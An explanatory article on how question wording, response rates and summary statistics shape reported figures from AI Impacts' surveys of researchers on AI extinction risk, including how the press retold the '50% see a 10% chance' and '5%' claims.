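# How question wording and small samples change reported expert opinion on AI risk

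## How a survey of experts produces a percentage

Claims about how much danger experts see in artificial intelligence (AI) usually come from surveys of AI researchers. The surveyors ask researchers to estimate the probability of some outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI, and then reduce hundreds or thousands of answers to one number. Nobody can check that number against past cases, as an insurer can check an estimate of house fires, because the event has never happened. The number records how a particular group of people answered the particular question they were asked.

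Many of the best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the AI Impacts survey) four times. Each time it wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and kept its questions almost identical to compare the answers across years.

### From a list of names to a headline

In early January 2024, a series of news stories reported that researchers see a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounted. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* is a typical example. The figure came from the 2023 round of the AI Impacts survey, and the surveyors have published enough for a reader to trace how it was produced.

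For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of researchers who had published in 2022 at six venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, or 92%. "AI researchers" in the headline therefore means people who published at these venues, which excludes anyone who builds large models at a company but publishes nothing. This gap may be growing. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the surveyors think their 2024 round probably underweights researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues.

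The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the surveyors offered payment to 1,003 people and none to another 1,003, compared how many answered, and decided to offer everyone $50. Of the 20,066 emails, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses.

Of the people the invitation reached at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question. This share is the **response rate**. (It would be 14% if bounced emails were counted.) Some 15,700 people received the email and did not answer. If their views differ from those of the people who did, the result will be off, an error statisticians call **non-response bias**. The error can run in either direction. People who worry about AI may be keener to fill in a survey about its future, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026),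 a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The size of the error can't be determined from the response rate alone, though AI Impacts argues that it is small in its own survey.

**Skipped-question bias** arises among people who have already started the survey. A respondent who finds talk of extinction silly might skip that question or quit, and the remaining answers would then overstate the group's worry. Surveyors can count the people who skip or quit. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology, Grace reports that 95% of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the final page, and that on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. In her worst case, the people who quit early were exactly the least worried 5%, and the least worried 5% of those who stayed skipped the extinction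 question. The true median would then lie at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, and the answer there was still 5%.

Most of the 2,778 respondents never saw the question behind the headline. To ask about many topics without exhausting anyone, the surveyors sent most questions to a random **subsample**, usually between 5% and 50% of respondents. They also wrote three **question variants** about extinction and gave each person one at random. The most general variant asked how likely it was that progress in AI would one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It drew 1,321 answers, from a little under half of the respondents. The rest got a different variant or, in a few cases, dropped out. Because the variants were assigned at random, the 1,321 fairly represent all the respondents, though with less precision. Kauk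 (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, used their answers as a benchmark, putting the same question to 241 language models and comparing the estimates.

Surveys use several variants of a question because of the **framing effect**, a change in answers that comes from the form of a question when its subject stays the same. Random assignment makes this effect measurable because the groups should differ only by chance, so if their answers are far apart, the wording is the likely cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025), the journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, reports that one way of asking about dates put the same milestone twice as far into the future as another.

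The surveyors then summarised the 1,321 answers. The median, which is the middle value when the answers are sorted, was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

Press coverage then changed the meaning of the number a little more. Gizmodo's headline left out disempowerment, so a question about extinction or something comparably bad became one about extinction alone. Its article opened by saying that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but loss of control appeared in a different variant of the question, which had a median answer of 10%. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, described the general question correctly but called 5% the mean prediction. It was the median, and the mean was more than three times as high.

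### The four rounds of the AI Impacts survey

The 2023 round is the largest of the four AI Impacts surveys. AI Impacts surveyed researchers for the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results about 21 months later, in September 2026. On the general extinction question, the median rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%.

Participation varied a lot between rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists the number of respondents in each. Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* reports that roughly a fifth of all authors at two conferences responded to the 2016 round.

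| Round | Authors invited from | Invitations | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML | about 1,700 (estimate) | 352 | about a fifth |
| 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML | about 4,300 (estimate) | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 sent, 18,459 delivered | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | the same six venues | 19,874 | 2,052, of whom 1,580 analysed | 10% |

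The two estimates in the table follow from dividing the number of respondents by the rounded response rate, so they are only approximate.

The last row needs some care because 472 of the 2,052 people who answered in 2024 had been invited by mistake. The surveyors removed them, and every published result is based on all or part of the remaining 1,580. Dividing 1,580 by 19,874 gives 8%, but that would understate the response rate, since the invitation list presumably included many more people who were invited by mistake and never answered. By AI Impacts' own count, the 2023 round was larger than the 2024 round, although it presents the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

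The pool was drawn from two venues in 2022 and six in 2023, so comparisons across the table have to allow for that change. It seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the four new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

### Three headlines from ten answers

Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of some catastrophe, and their answers, in percent, are 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 50 and 90. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, so it is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, or 17.3%. A third common summary is the **threshold share**, the percentage of respondents whose estimate is at or above a stated level. Four of the ten experts gave an estimate of 10% or more, so the threshold share at that level is 40%.

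A journalist could therefore correctly write that experts see a 5% chance of catastrophe, that experts on average put the chance at 17%, or that four in ten experts see a chance of at least 10%. These statements sound as if they describe different groups of people, and a reader who sees only one cannot work out the others.

Small changes to the ten answers show what each summary responds to.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
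|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 17.3% | 40% |
| The 90 becomes 10 | 5% | 9.3% | 40% |
| Both 5s become 10 | 10% | 18.3% | 60% |
| Both 10s become 9 | 5% | 17.1% | 20% |

One very worried person accounts for just over half of the mean, but the median doesn't change when that person's answer does. The share of experts who meet a threshold depends on where the threshold is set, and it falls by half if two experts each shift their answers by one point.

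The real answers show much the same pattern as the invented ones. In 2023 the general question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question. Reporters choose different figures from these results. The January 2024 stories led with the median, while Vox quoted the share at 10% or more as the headline result. Portfolio, covering the 2024 round, reported that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance.

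Medians also need not add up to 100%, even when each respondent's answers do. Another question in the survey asks respondents to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of very advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the five means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%, which sum to 100%. The medians were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, which sum to 75%. No respondent whose answers totaled 100% could have given all five medians, so a sentence that begins "the median researcher believes" and lists several of them does not describe any particular person.

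### Why the answer is so often 5% or 10%

Those medians are all multiples of five because people asked for a probability mostly answer in round numbers. Very few will write 4% or 7% for an event they can barely picture. Answers therefore cluster on a few values, and since the median is either one person's answer or the midpoint of two, it tends to be 1%, 5%, 10% or 50%. Grace's FAQ gives eight medians, covering every extinction-related question in the first three rounds, and each is either 5% or 10%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, shows the same pattern in estimates of time. When respondents said how many years it would take until machines could do every job, the median answers were 50, 100 and 200 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

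The share of respondents who answered exactly 5% can be estimated roughly. On the question about five outcomes, 57.8% of the 2023 respondents gave at least 5% to "extremely bad", and 38% gave at least 10%. About a fifth therefore answered somewhere from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them presumably wrote 5. When many people give the median answer itself, the groups above and below it can each be well short of half. Vox therefore used a common but unreliable explanation when it told readers that a median of 5% means half of the researchers gave a higher estimate and half a lower one.

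The clustering of answers on round numbers also affects how one reads a trend. When many people give the same answer, the median stays there while opinion drifts, then jumps to the next round number once enough people have changed their answers. In the table of invented answers, two people who move from 5 to 10 double the median and raise the mean by one point. Something similar may have happened between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, when the median doubled and the mean rose by about two points. "Researchers' estimate of extinction risk has doubled" would be true of the median but would give a poor idea of how far the whole group had moved.

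Threshold shares have a related weakness, because many experts answer with exactly the usual threshold of 10%. Felton quotes the surveyors' 2024 preprint as counting respondents who estimated a "greater than 10 percent" chance, whereas the abstract of the journal paper has "at least a 10% chance". Only the second phrase includes people who answered exactly 10%. Among the ten invented experts, 40% gave at least 10%, but only 20% gave more than 10%.

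### What the margin of error covers

Even with a perfect question and full cooperation, a sample differs from the group it came from by luck. For a percentage such as a threshold share, the usual measure of this is the 95% margin of error. If the share is near one half and *n* people answered, it is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

The 0.25 is the share multiplied by its complement, 0.5 × 0.5, the largest value this product can take. The square root gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's share and the true share. About 95% of random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one.

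| People who answered | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 44 | ±15 percentage points |
| 162 | ±8 percentage points |
| 1,321 | ±3 percentage points |

With 44 answers, a reported 50% is compatible with anything from 35% to 65%. Because of the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people. In the formula, *n* is the number of people who answered that particular question, which in the AI Impacts survey is often far below the number in the headline. The formula applies only to shares, so means and medians need other methods.

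The margin of error assumes that respondents were chosen at random, and it measures only the error due to chance. In 2023 the surveyors wrote to everyone on their list, and the 2,778 respondents were the people who chose to answer. Suppose that 15% of a group respond, and that half of the respondents give an answer of at least 10%, but only 30% of the nonrespondents would have done so. The true share would be 33%, but a survey with 1,321 answers would report 50%, plus or minus 3 percentage points.

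The margin-of-error formula doesn't account for wording either, because its only input is the sample size, *n*. The 13-point gap between 38% and 51% in the 2023 round came from asking the same pool of people different questions, and it is more than four times the margin of error for 1,321 answers.

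## The claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction

The best-known claim from these surveys is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI driving humanity to extinction. It goes back to the 2022 AI Impacts survey, and people who had no part in the survey brought it to a wide audience in the spring of 2023.

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of the tech industry, used this claim in a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". They gave the talk on 9 March 2023, according to Boing Boing's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In a transcript from The Singju Post, they tell their audience that "50% of AI researchers believe there's a 10% or greater chance" of human extinction "from our inability to control AI". They then ask who would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

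In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a Time magazine article published on 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) wrote that "half of AI researchers give AI at least 10% chance of causing human extinction". Later in the article he wrote "half of all AI researchers", and both times he linked to AI Impacts' results. He compared AI to an asteroid that half of all astronomers thought had at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity.

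Some versions differed even more from the source. Manila Bulletin's *The dark side of AI* said that half of the researchers whom Harris and Raskin "spoke to" held this view, though the answers came from AI Impacts' questionnaire. The historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that "over 700 top academics" had answered the question. Sundin's (2023) rebuttal for Warp News, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, pointed out that far fewer had answered it.

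### What the 2022 respondents answered

AI Impacts randomly divided everyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 between its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and another team's survey. It contacted about 4,271 people from its share, and 738 responded between 12 June and 3 August 2022, some only in part.

The 2016 round had no question about extinction. In 2022 the surveyors added two variants of one and showed one or the other to a subsample of respondents. The first, which the 2023 round reused, asked how likely AI was to lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The second asked how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%.

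AI Impacts gives these medians on its results page without the number of people behind each, but it published the anonymized answers, so its critics could count them. In Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt found 149 answers to the general variant and 162 to the control variant. Sundin gives the same numbers and adds that 559 people answered the older question about five long-run outcomes.

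| Group | People | Share of those contacted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted | about 4,271 | 100% | |
| Responded | 738 | 17% | 100% |
| Answered the question about five outcomes | 559 | 13% | 76% |
| Answered the control variant | 162 | 3.8% | 22% |
| Answered the general variant | 149 | 3.5% | 20% |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also fact-checked the claim. Techdirt quotes her finding that only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher". Since 81 is half of 162, Harris and Raskin's "50%" was based on a real result from the control variant.

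The result was so close that two respondents could make the difference between a headline of 10% and a headline of 5%. With 162 answers ordered from lowest to highest, the median is halfway between the 81st and the 82nd. If exactly 81 people gave 10% or more, the 81st answer was below 10% and the 82nd was at or above it, so the median should be slightly under the 10% that AI Impacts reports. The surveyors may have rounded, or cleaned the data a little differently from Mitchell. The median is at least 10% if 82 people answer 10% or more. If only 80 do, it drops below 10%, probably to 5%, because people tend to give round numbers.

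### What changed in the retelling

Harris and Raskin kept the idea of control, but they presented the result of one question variant as the finding of the whole survey. Their audience could not tell that a similar, broader question had produced a median half as high. Sundin rightly objects to this choice.

Tegmark left out control, so his sentence is closest to the general variant, but the answers to that variant don't support it. The median of the 149 answers, the 75th, was 5%, so at most 74 people, just under half, can have given a higher number. The real figure may be well below that. His sentence would fit the 2024 round, which had a median of 10%, better than the round he cited.

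All of these versions dropped the phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". It is hard to say how much this matters, because no question in 2022 asked about extinction alone. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace lists the ambiguity between extinction and disempowerment among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about those. She thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead people.

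Finally, the respondents became "AI researchers", or "all AI researchers". The surveyors had written to authors at two machine learning conferences, and most didn't reply, so the people who answered may not be typical of the field. That is a separate problem from the small number of answers. Techdirt calls it a stretch to treat 81 people as half of a field with hundreds of thousands of members, but a sample can be a tiny part of a population and still describe it well, as opinion polls of a thousand voters do.

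| Version | Whose view | Outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control variant, 2022 | 81 of 162 respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Inability to control AI |
| Harris and Raskin's talk | Half of AI researchers | Extinction | Inability to control AI |
| Tegmark | Half of AI researchers, then half of "all" | Extinction | AI |
| Manila Bulletin | Half of the researchers Harris and Raskin "spoke to" | Extinction | Inability to control AI |

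### The 48% from a different question

In its summary of the 2022 round, AI Impacts reported that 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, a figure that is easy to confuse with the 50%. It also reported that 25% put the chance at zero. Both figures come from the question about five outcomes, which 559 people answered, more than three times as many as answered the control variant.

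The two questions differ in substance as well as wording. Respondents to the one about five outcomes were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Someone who thought HLMI had a 50% chance of ever arriving, and a 20% chance of going extremely badly if it did, would answer 20% to this question but put the overall chance of a disaster from HLMI at only 10%. The question also mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could have had other disasters in mind.

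The day before Harris and Raskin's talk, Grace (2023) published the full spread of answers in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* and noted that nearly half of respondents gave 10% or more. She guessed that many of them meant extinction-level disasters, because the two new variants of the question had received similarly high answers.

A short retelling based on the 48% figure can still be roughly correct. *AI 'race to recklessness' could have dire consequences* transcribes an NBC interview with Harris and Raskin in which the presenter, Lester Holt, described a survey where "nearly half" of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". Holt attributed the view to a survey, kept "nearly", and treated extinction as an example. He left out only the low response rate and the assumption about HLMI. In his reply, Raskin returned to the plane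 comparison and "50% of the engineers".

The same 559 answers also support optimistic headlines. Sundin counted 110 people (20%) who gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, against 50 people (9%) who gave an extremely bad outcome that much. As a parody, he suggested reporting a 50% chance of paradise, the sum of the mean probabilities for the two good outcomes (24% and 26%). The parody stretches "on balance good" to mean paradise, just as the claim he was attacking stretches "extremely bad" to mean extinction. Grace reports that the share of people giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 50% chance grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022.

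### Whether the question had a 4% response rate

Sundin's main argument against the claim was that the question behind it had a response rate of 4%. He divided the 162 people who answered by the 4,271 whom AI Impacts had contacted, which gives 3.8%. He argued that nobody should draw far-reaching conclusions from such a low rate.

The arithmetic is right, but the result isn't a response rate in the usual sense. It combines two very different steps:

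162 / 4,271 = (738 / 4,271) × (162 / 738) ≈ 17% × 22% ≈ 4%

The 17% depended on whether researchers chose to respond, which could introduce non-response bias. The 22% came mostly from a random draw by the survey software, which makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it.

Sundin's 4% rate can't be used to judge how biased the participants are, because it depends on how many respondents were given each variant. If AI Impacts had given the control variant to all 738 respondents, the rate would have risen to about 17%. If it had written twenty variants and given each to about 37 people, the rate for each would have fallen below 1%. In both cases, the same people would have taken the survey for the same reasons.

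This defence assumes that few people who saw the control variant skipped it, and that AI Impacts assigned the questions at random. In 2023 respondents answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, but AI Impacts gives no such figure for 2022. The random assignment had a small exception, because AI Impacts gave people who had taken part in earlier surveys the questions they had received before. Those surveys had also assigned questions at random, so this shouldn't have sorted people by opinion.

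Grace's reply to critics is weaker for the 2022 survey than for the 2023 survey it was written about. In the FAQ for AI Impacts, she answers the complaint that only a handful of people saw the extinction questions by noting that 95% of the 2023 respondents answered one of the three variants. In 2022, 311 of the 738 respondents (42%) answered one of the two variants. They were selected at random, so their answers are representative of all 738, but Harari's "over 700" was more than twice the actual number.

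### How precise 162 answers are

The random draw makes the result less precise. With 162 answers, the margin of error for a share near one half is about 8 percentage points, so the share answering 10% or more could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 58%. The margin for estimating what all 738 respondents would have said is slightly smaller, about 7 points, because the 162 make up more than a fifth of them. For the 48% on the question about five outcomes, which has 559 answers, the margin is about 4 points. "Around half" is a fair description of both results, as long as it refers to respondents and to the question they answered.

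A median needs a different calculation. Each randomly chosen respondent is equally likely to fall below or above the true median, so the number who fall below it behaves like the number of heads in 162 coin tosses. On average that number is 81, with a standard deviation of √162 / 2, or about 6.4. In 95% of samples it will be within 1.96 standard deviations of 81, which is about 12.5 either way, and therefore between 69 and 93. The true median then lies somewhere between the 69th and the 94th of the 162 ordered answers. (This assumes that hardly anyone's answer is exactly at the median. When many people give the same round number, the range is if anything more cautious than it needs to be.)

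By Mitchell's count, the 69th answer is below 10% and the 94th is at 10% or more, so the data can't show whether the median of all respondents would have been 10% or something lower, such as 5%. The same calculation for the general variant gives a range from the 63rd to the 87th of 149 answers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which first announced the results, suggested that the two medians might differ only because different people answered each variant and opinion was nearly split between 5% and 10%.

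The critics had a point about precision, but a smaller one than the "4%" figure suggests. If the true share were 42%, "half of respondents" would be a modest exaggeration, but concern would still be widespread.

### The 10% of September 2026

In September 2026, a 10% risk of extinction made headlines again, this time as one person's estimate. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build systems they couldn't control. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, supported him on X. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%.

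Some news coverage changed the estimate from the start. In McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, the headline attributed the number to one researcher and kept the ten-year limit. But Fox Business also gave the page the title "Senior Anthropic official admits AI extinction risk is greater than 10 percent", which drops the time limit and uses "admits", presenting a guess as a known fact. The Los Angeles Times, in a summary above its article, credited the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changed the period to "this decade", which had about four years left at most.

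Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes that week's public alarm to the discovery that leading AI researchers routinely put the risk of extinction at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more. Such numbers can be worth knowing, since the people who give them understand the technology well. But these are individuals whose estimates became news, not a random sample of a larger group, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who offer these probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling". That is largely true of survey respondents too, but surveys also include people who would never post their estimates on X.

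Hubinger's estimate is also a much stronger claim than the 10% of 2022. He set a limit of ten years, while neither 2022 variant had a time limit. The 2022 respondents, in aggregate, did not expect an even chance of HLMI until 2059, so many of them were presumably thinking of a more distant danger. His estimate also covered only extinction, not disempowerment. AI Impacts published its 2024 median of 10% in the same month, and a reader could easily have thought the two numbers confirmed each other.

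Both Anthropic researchers also spoke for others. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger wrote, and Coxon said the same of "the people building AI". They may well be right about their colleagues, but neither said how many agree, and "could" is compatible with a probability of 1% as well as 50%. It would take a survey to find out how many people at these companies would say 10%.

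## Four wordings of the extinction question and one question that did not mention it

In 2022, too few people answered the general and control variants to show whether their medians, 5% and 10%, differed because of wording or chance. The 2023 round was a better test because it drew 1,982 answers to the same two variants. AI Impacts also added a third variant with a time limit, and nearly everyone answered the older question about five long-run outcomes. The survey therefore measured much the same worry in four ways, within one group of people in October 2023.

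### What the respondents read

All three variants begin with "What probability do you put on" and contain the words "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the general variant and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control variant. The 100-year variant adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general one. About half of the respondents got the general variant, and about a quarter got each of the others.

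The question about five outcomes came earlier in the survey and began, "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist." It then asked how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity overall in the long run. Respondents had to say "how probable you find the following kinds of impact, with probabilities adding to 100%". The best of the five outcomes was "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between them came "on balance good" and "on balance bad", with "more or less neutral" in the middle.

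Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Question | People | Median | Mean | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General variant | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control variant | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year variant | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Five outcomes, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The last column includes answers of exactly 10%. In the text of their journal paper, Grace and colleagues keep the preprint's wording, "greater than 10%", and the technology news site VentureBeat repeated it. That wording can't be right, because if 51% of the people who got the control variant had answered more than 10%, their median would also have been more than 10%.

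### A part that scored higher than the whole

The general variant's probability should be at least as high as the control variant's, because it covers every scenario the control variant covers and more. Both variants include the scenario in which humans fail to control a future AI system and it wipes them out. But people might also keep full control of their AI systems and use them to design a pathogen or set up a permanent dictatorship, and these scenarios count only under the general variant.

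The answers went the other way, with the control variant having the higher median, mean and share at 10% or more. Each respondent saw only one variant, so none contradicted themselves. But the software assigned the variants at random, so the groups' averages should have followed the same rule as one consistent person's answers. The 2022 means showed the same pattern, with 20.5% for the control variant and 15.7% for the general one.

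The 100-year variant also covers only part of what the general variant covers, and in this case the answers were lower, as they logically should be. The mean was 1.8 percentage points lower, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more was six points lower. Both medians were 5%, however, and Felton's article for IFLScience told readers that the two questions had produced the same prediction. Taken at face value, the means imply that respondents put almost nine-tenths of the danger within the next century. But they may have paid little attention to the time limit, because few people have separate views about the years after 2123.

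### Why naming a cause can raise an estimate

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, two psychologists, offered an explanation for results like this in *Support Theory* (1994). In their account, people who estimate a probability are judging a description of an event, and two descriptions of the same event can get different answers. They weigh the evidence that comes to mind for the description against the evidence for its alternative:

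judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here B is the alternative to A, and s stands for "support", the strength of the evidence a person can think of. If "future AI advances" brings to mind one unit of support for a catastrophe and nine units for no catastrophe, the estimate is 1/10, or 10%. If naming a cause raises the support for a catastrophe to two units, the estimate becomes 2/11, or about 18%.

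Naming a cause could raise estimates by reminding people of a possibility they had overlooked, or by making one they already had in mind more vivid. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, the estimates people gave for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes of death added up to more than the estimate for natural causes as a whole. "Future AI advances" is a similarly broad label, while "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" suggests how AI could cause extinction.

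The theory mainly predicts that estimates for the parts will add up to more than the estimate for the whole. The control variant was a more extreme case, in which a single part got a higher estimate than the whole. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described that case in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). As in the AI Impacts survey, they gave two versions of a question to separate groups. One asked about a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than a thousand people, and the other asked about a California earthquake that causes such a flood. The earthquake version got higher estimates, although the other version includes every flood it covers.

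### Whether luck could explain the gap

The published standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers were spread, make it possible to test whether luck could have produced the gap. They were 23 points for the general variant and 26 for the control variant. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, which gives 0.63 points for the general variant and 1.01 for the control variant. The standard error of the difference between them is

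√(0.63² + 1.01²) ≈ 1.2 points

The means were 3.2 points apart, or about 2.7 standard errors. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 gap was wider, at 4.8 points, but the control variant had only 162 answers and the general one 149, so the gap was about 1.8 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Combining the two rounds, each weighted by its precision, gives a gap of about 3.5 points, or 3.2 standard errors.

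The wording probably mattered, but the medians exaggerate how much. The general variant's median was 5% because 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, while the control variant's was 10% because 51% did. That four-point difference is only about 1.7 standard errors. The medians suggest that mentioning control doubles researchers' estimate of the danger, while the means suggest that it raises the estimate by about a fifth.

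Even the means call for some caution. Three variants allow three pairwise comparisons, and a reader who picks out the most surprising one will sometimes be picking a chance difference. Even if the difference isn't due to chance, Tversky and Koehler's explanation may be wrong. Some respondents could have read the control variant as asking how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control AI, which would raise their answers without any error of judgment. Others might have taken "human inability" to mean a long decline in which people hand over one decision after another, and thought that more likely to lead to disempowerment than anything "AI advances" suggested to them.

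In a future round, the surveyors could distinguish between these explanations by asking one group for the general probability of catastrophe and another for the separate probabilities of catastrophe through loss of control, deliberate misuse and anything else. If the three probabilities added up to much more than the first group's answer, that would be good evidence for Tversky and Koehler's account.

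### The same people asked to divide 100%

The largest gap in the 2023 results is between the question about five outcomes and the three variants. Respondents gave "extremely bad" a mean of 9%, a little over half of the general variant's 16.2%. This time the surveyors asked the same people both kinds of question, so a difference between groups can't explain the gap.

The direction is surprising, because assuming that HLMI will exist should raise the answers of anyone who doubts that it will. Something else must have lowered the answers by more than this assumption raised them.

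The format is one possible explanation. A respondent who divides 100% among five outcomes sees four alternatives to catastrophe and assigns a share to each. In Tversky and Koehler's formula, spelling out the alternatives raises s(B), which lowers the estimate for A. Someone who gives 50% to "extremely bad" also has only 50% left for the other outcomes, whereas respondents to the variants give a single number and leave the rest unstated. The questions also differ in content. A future in which humans have permanently lost power but live in comfort would count as disempowerment under the variants, but a respondent could reasonably classify it as "on balance bad" or even "more or less neutral" in the five-outcome question.

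The choice of question also affects the trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of people who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The fall is far too large to be due to chance. Over the same period, the general variant's mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have reported a sharp fall in concern or no change, depending on the question. The general variant had so few answers in 2022 that the true mean could have fallen by two or three points, but a fall of five points is unlikely.

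Even the same question can get different answers. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML about the five outcomes, and 524 of the 2,652 people they contacted took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. AI Impacts got a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### "5%", "one in six" and "up to half"

In the 2023 results, "researchers see a 5% chance" is the median of the 1,321 answers to the general variant, and "one in six" is their mean. "Up to half of researchers see at least a 10% chance" is based on the wording with the highest share of such answers, the control variant, where about 340 of 661 people gave one. All three headlines are defensible if the reader learns which question and which summary statistic they come from.

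VentureBeat wrote that "roughly half of all respondents" saw a greater than 10% chance, depending on how the question was posed. When the three variants are pooled, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more, so "roughly half" is fair if "greater than 10%" is corrected to "10% or more". The same article said that close to 58% of participants called extremely bad outcomes a "nontrivial possibility", but respondents didn't use that phrase. Grace and colleagues used it to describe any answer of 5% or more.

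AI Impacts was more careful in its own blog summary. It wrote that median respondents put "5% or more" on "human extinction or similar", that a third to a half of participants gave 10% or more, and that these results came from four questions. This keeps disempowerment, at least as "or similar", and shows that the answer varied. The passage leaves out the means, which would have made the results look worse, and the fact that one question assumed HLMI and another had a time limit.

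The January 2024 headlines left out the words "or more" and presented 5% as the estimate. In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Grace treats 5% as a floor for the median view. She reasons that if a typical respondent sees a 5% chance of catastrophe within a hundred years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%. Likewise, if the respondent sees a 5% chance of catastrophe from one particular cause, the chance from all causes must be at least 5%.

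### How the median doubled in 2024

The general variant's median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the 2024 round, while its mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, about 621 of the 1,321 people gave 10% or more, roughly 40 short of the 661 needed for a median of 10%. If 40 people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled, but the mean would have risen by only 0.15 points.

The mean actually rose by 2.1 points, so the change probably involved more than a few people crossing the 10% threshold. Portfolio also pools the three variants, which gives 1,489 answers with a mean of 18.2% and 51% of them at 10% or more. The same pooling for 2023 gives a mean of 16.6% and a share of 47%. Opinion seems to have moved by a few points, which happened to take the share at 10% or more past half.

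Even that shift is uncertain. If about half of the 1,489 people got the general variant, as in 2023, and their answers varied about as much as they did then, a rise of 2.1 points is about two standard errors, which is roughly the most that chance would usually produce. The shift could also reflect a different sample, because the surveyors invited authors from a later year and a smaller share of them responded.

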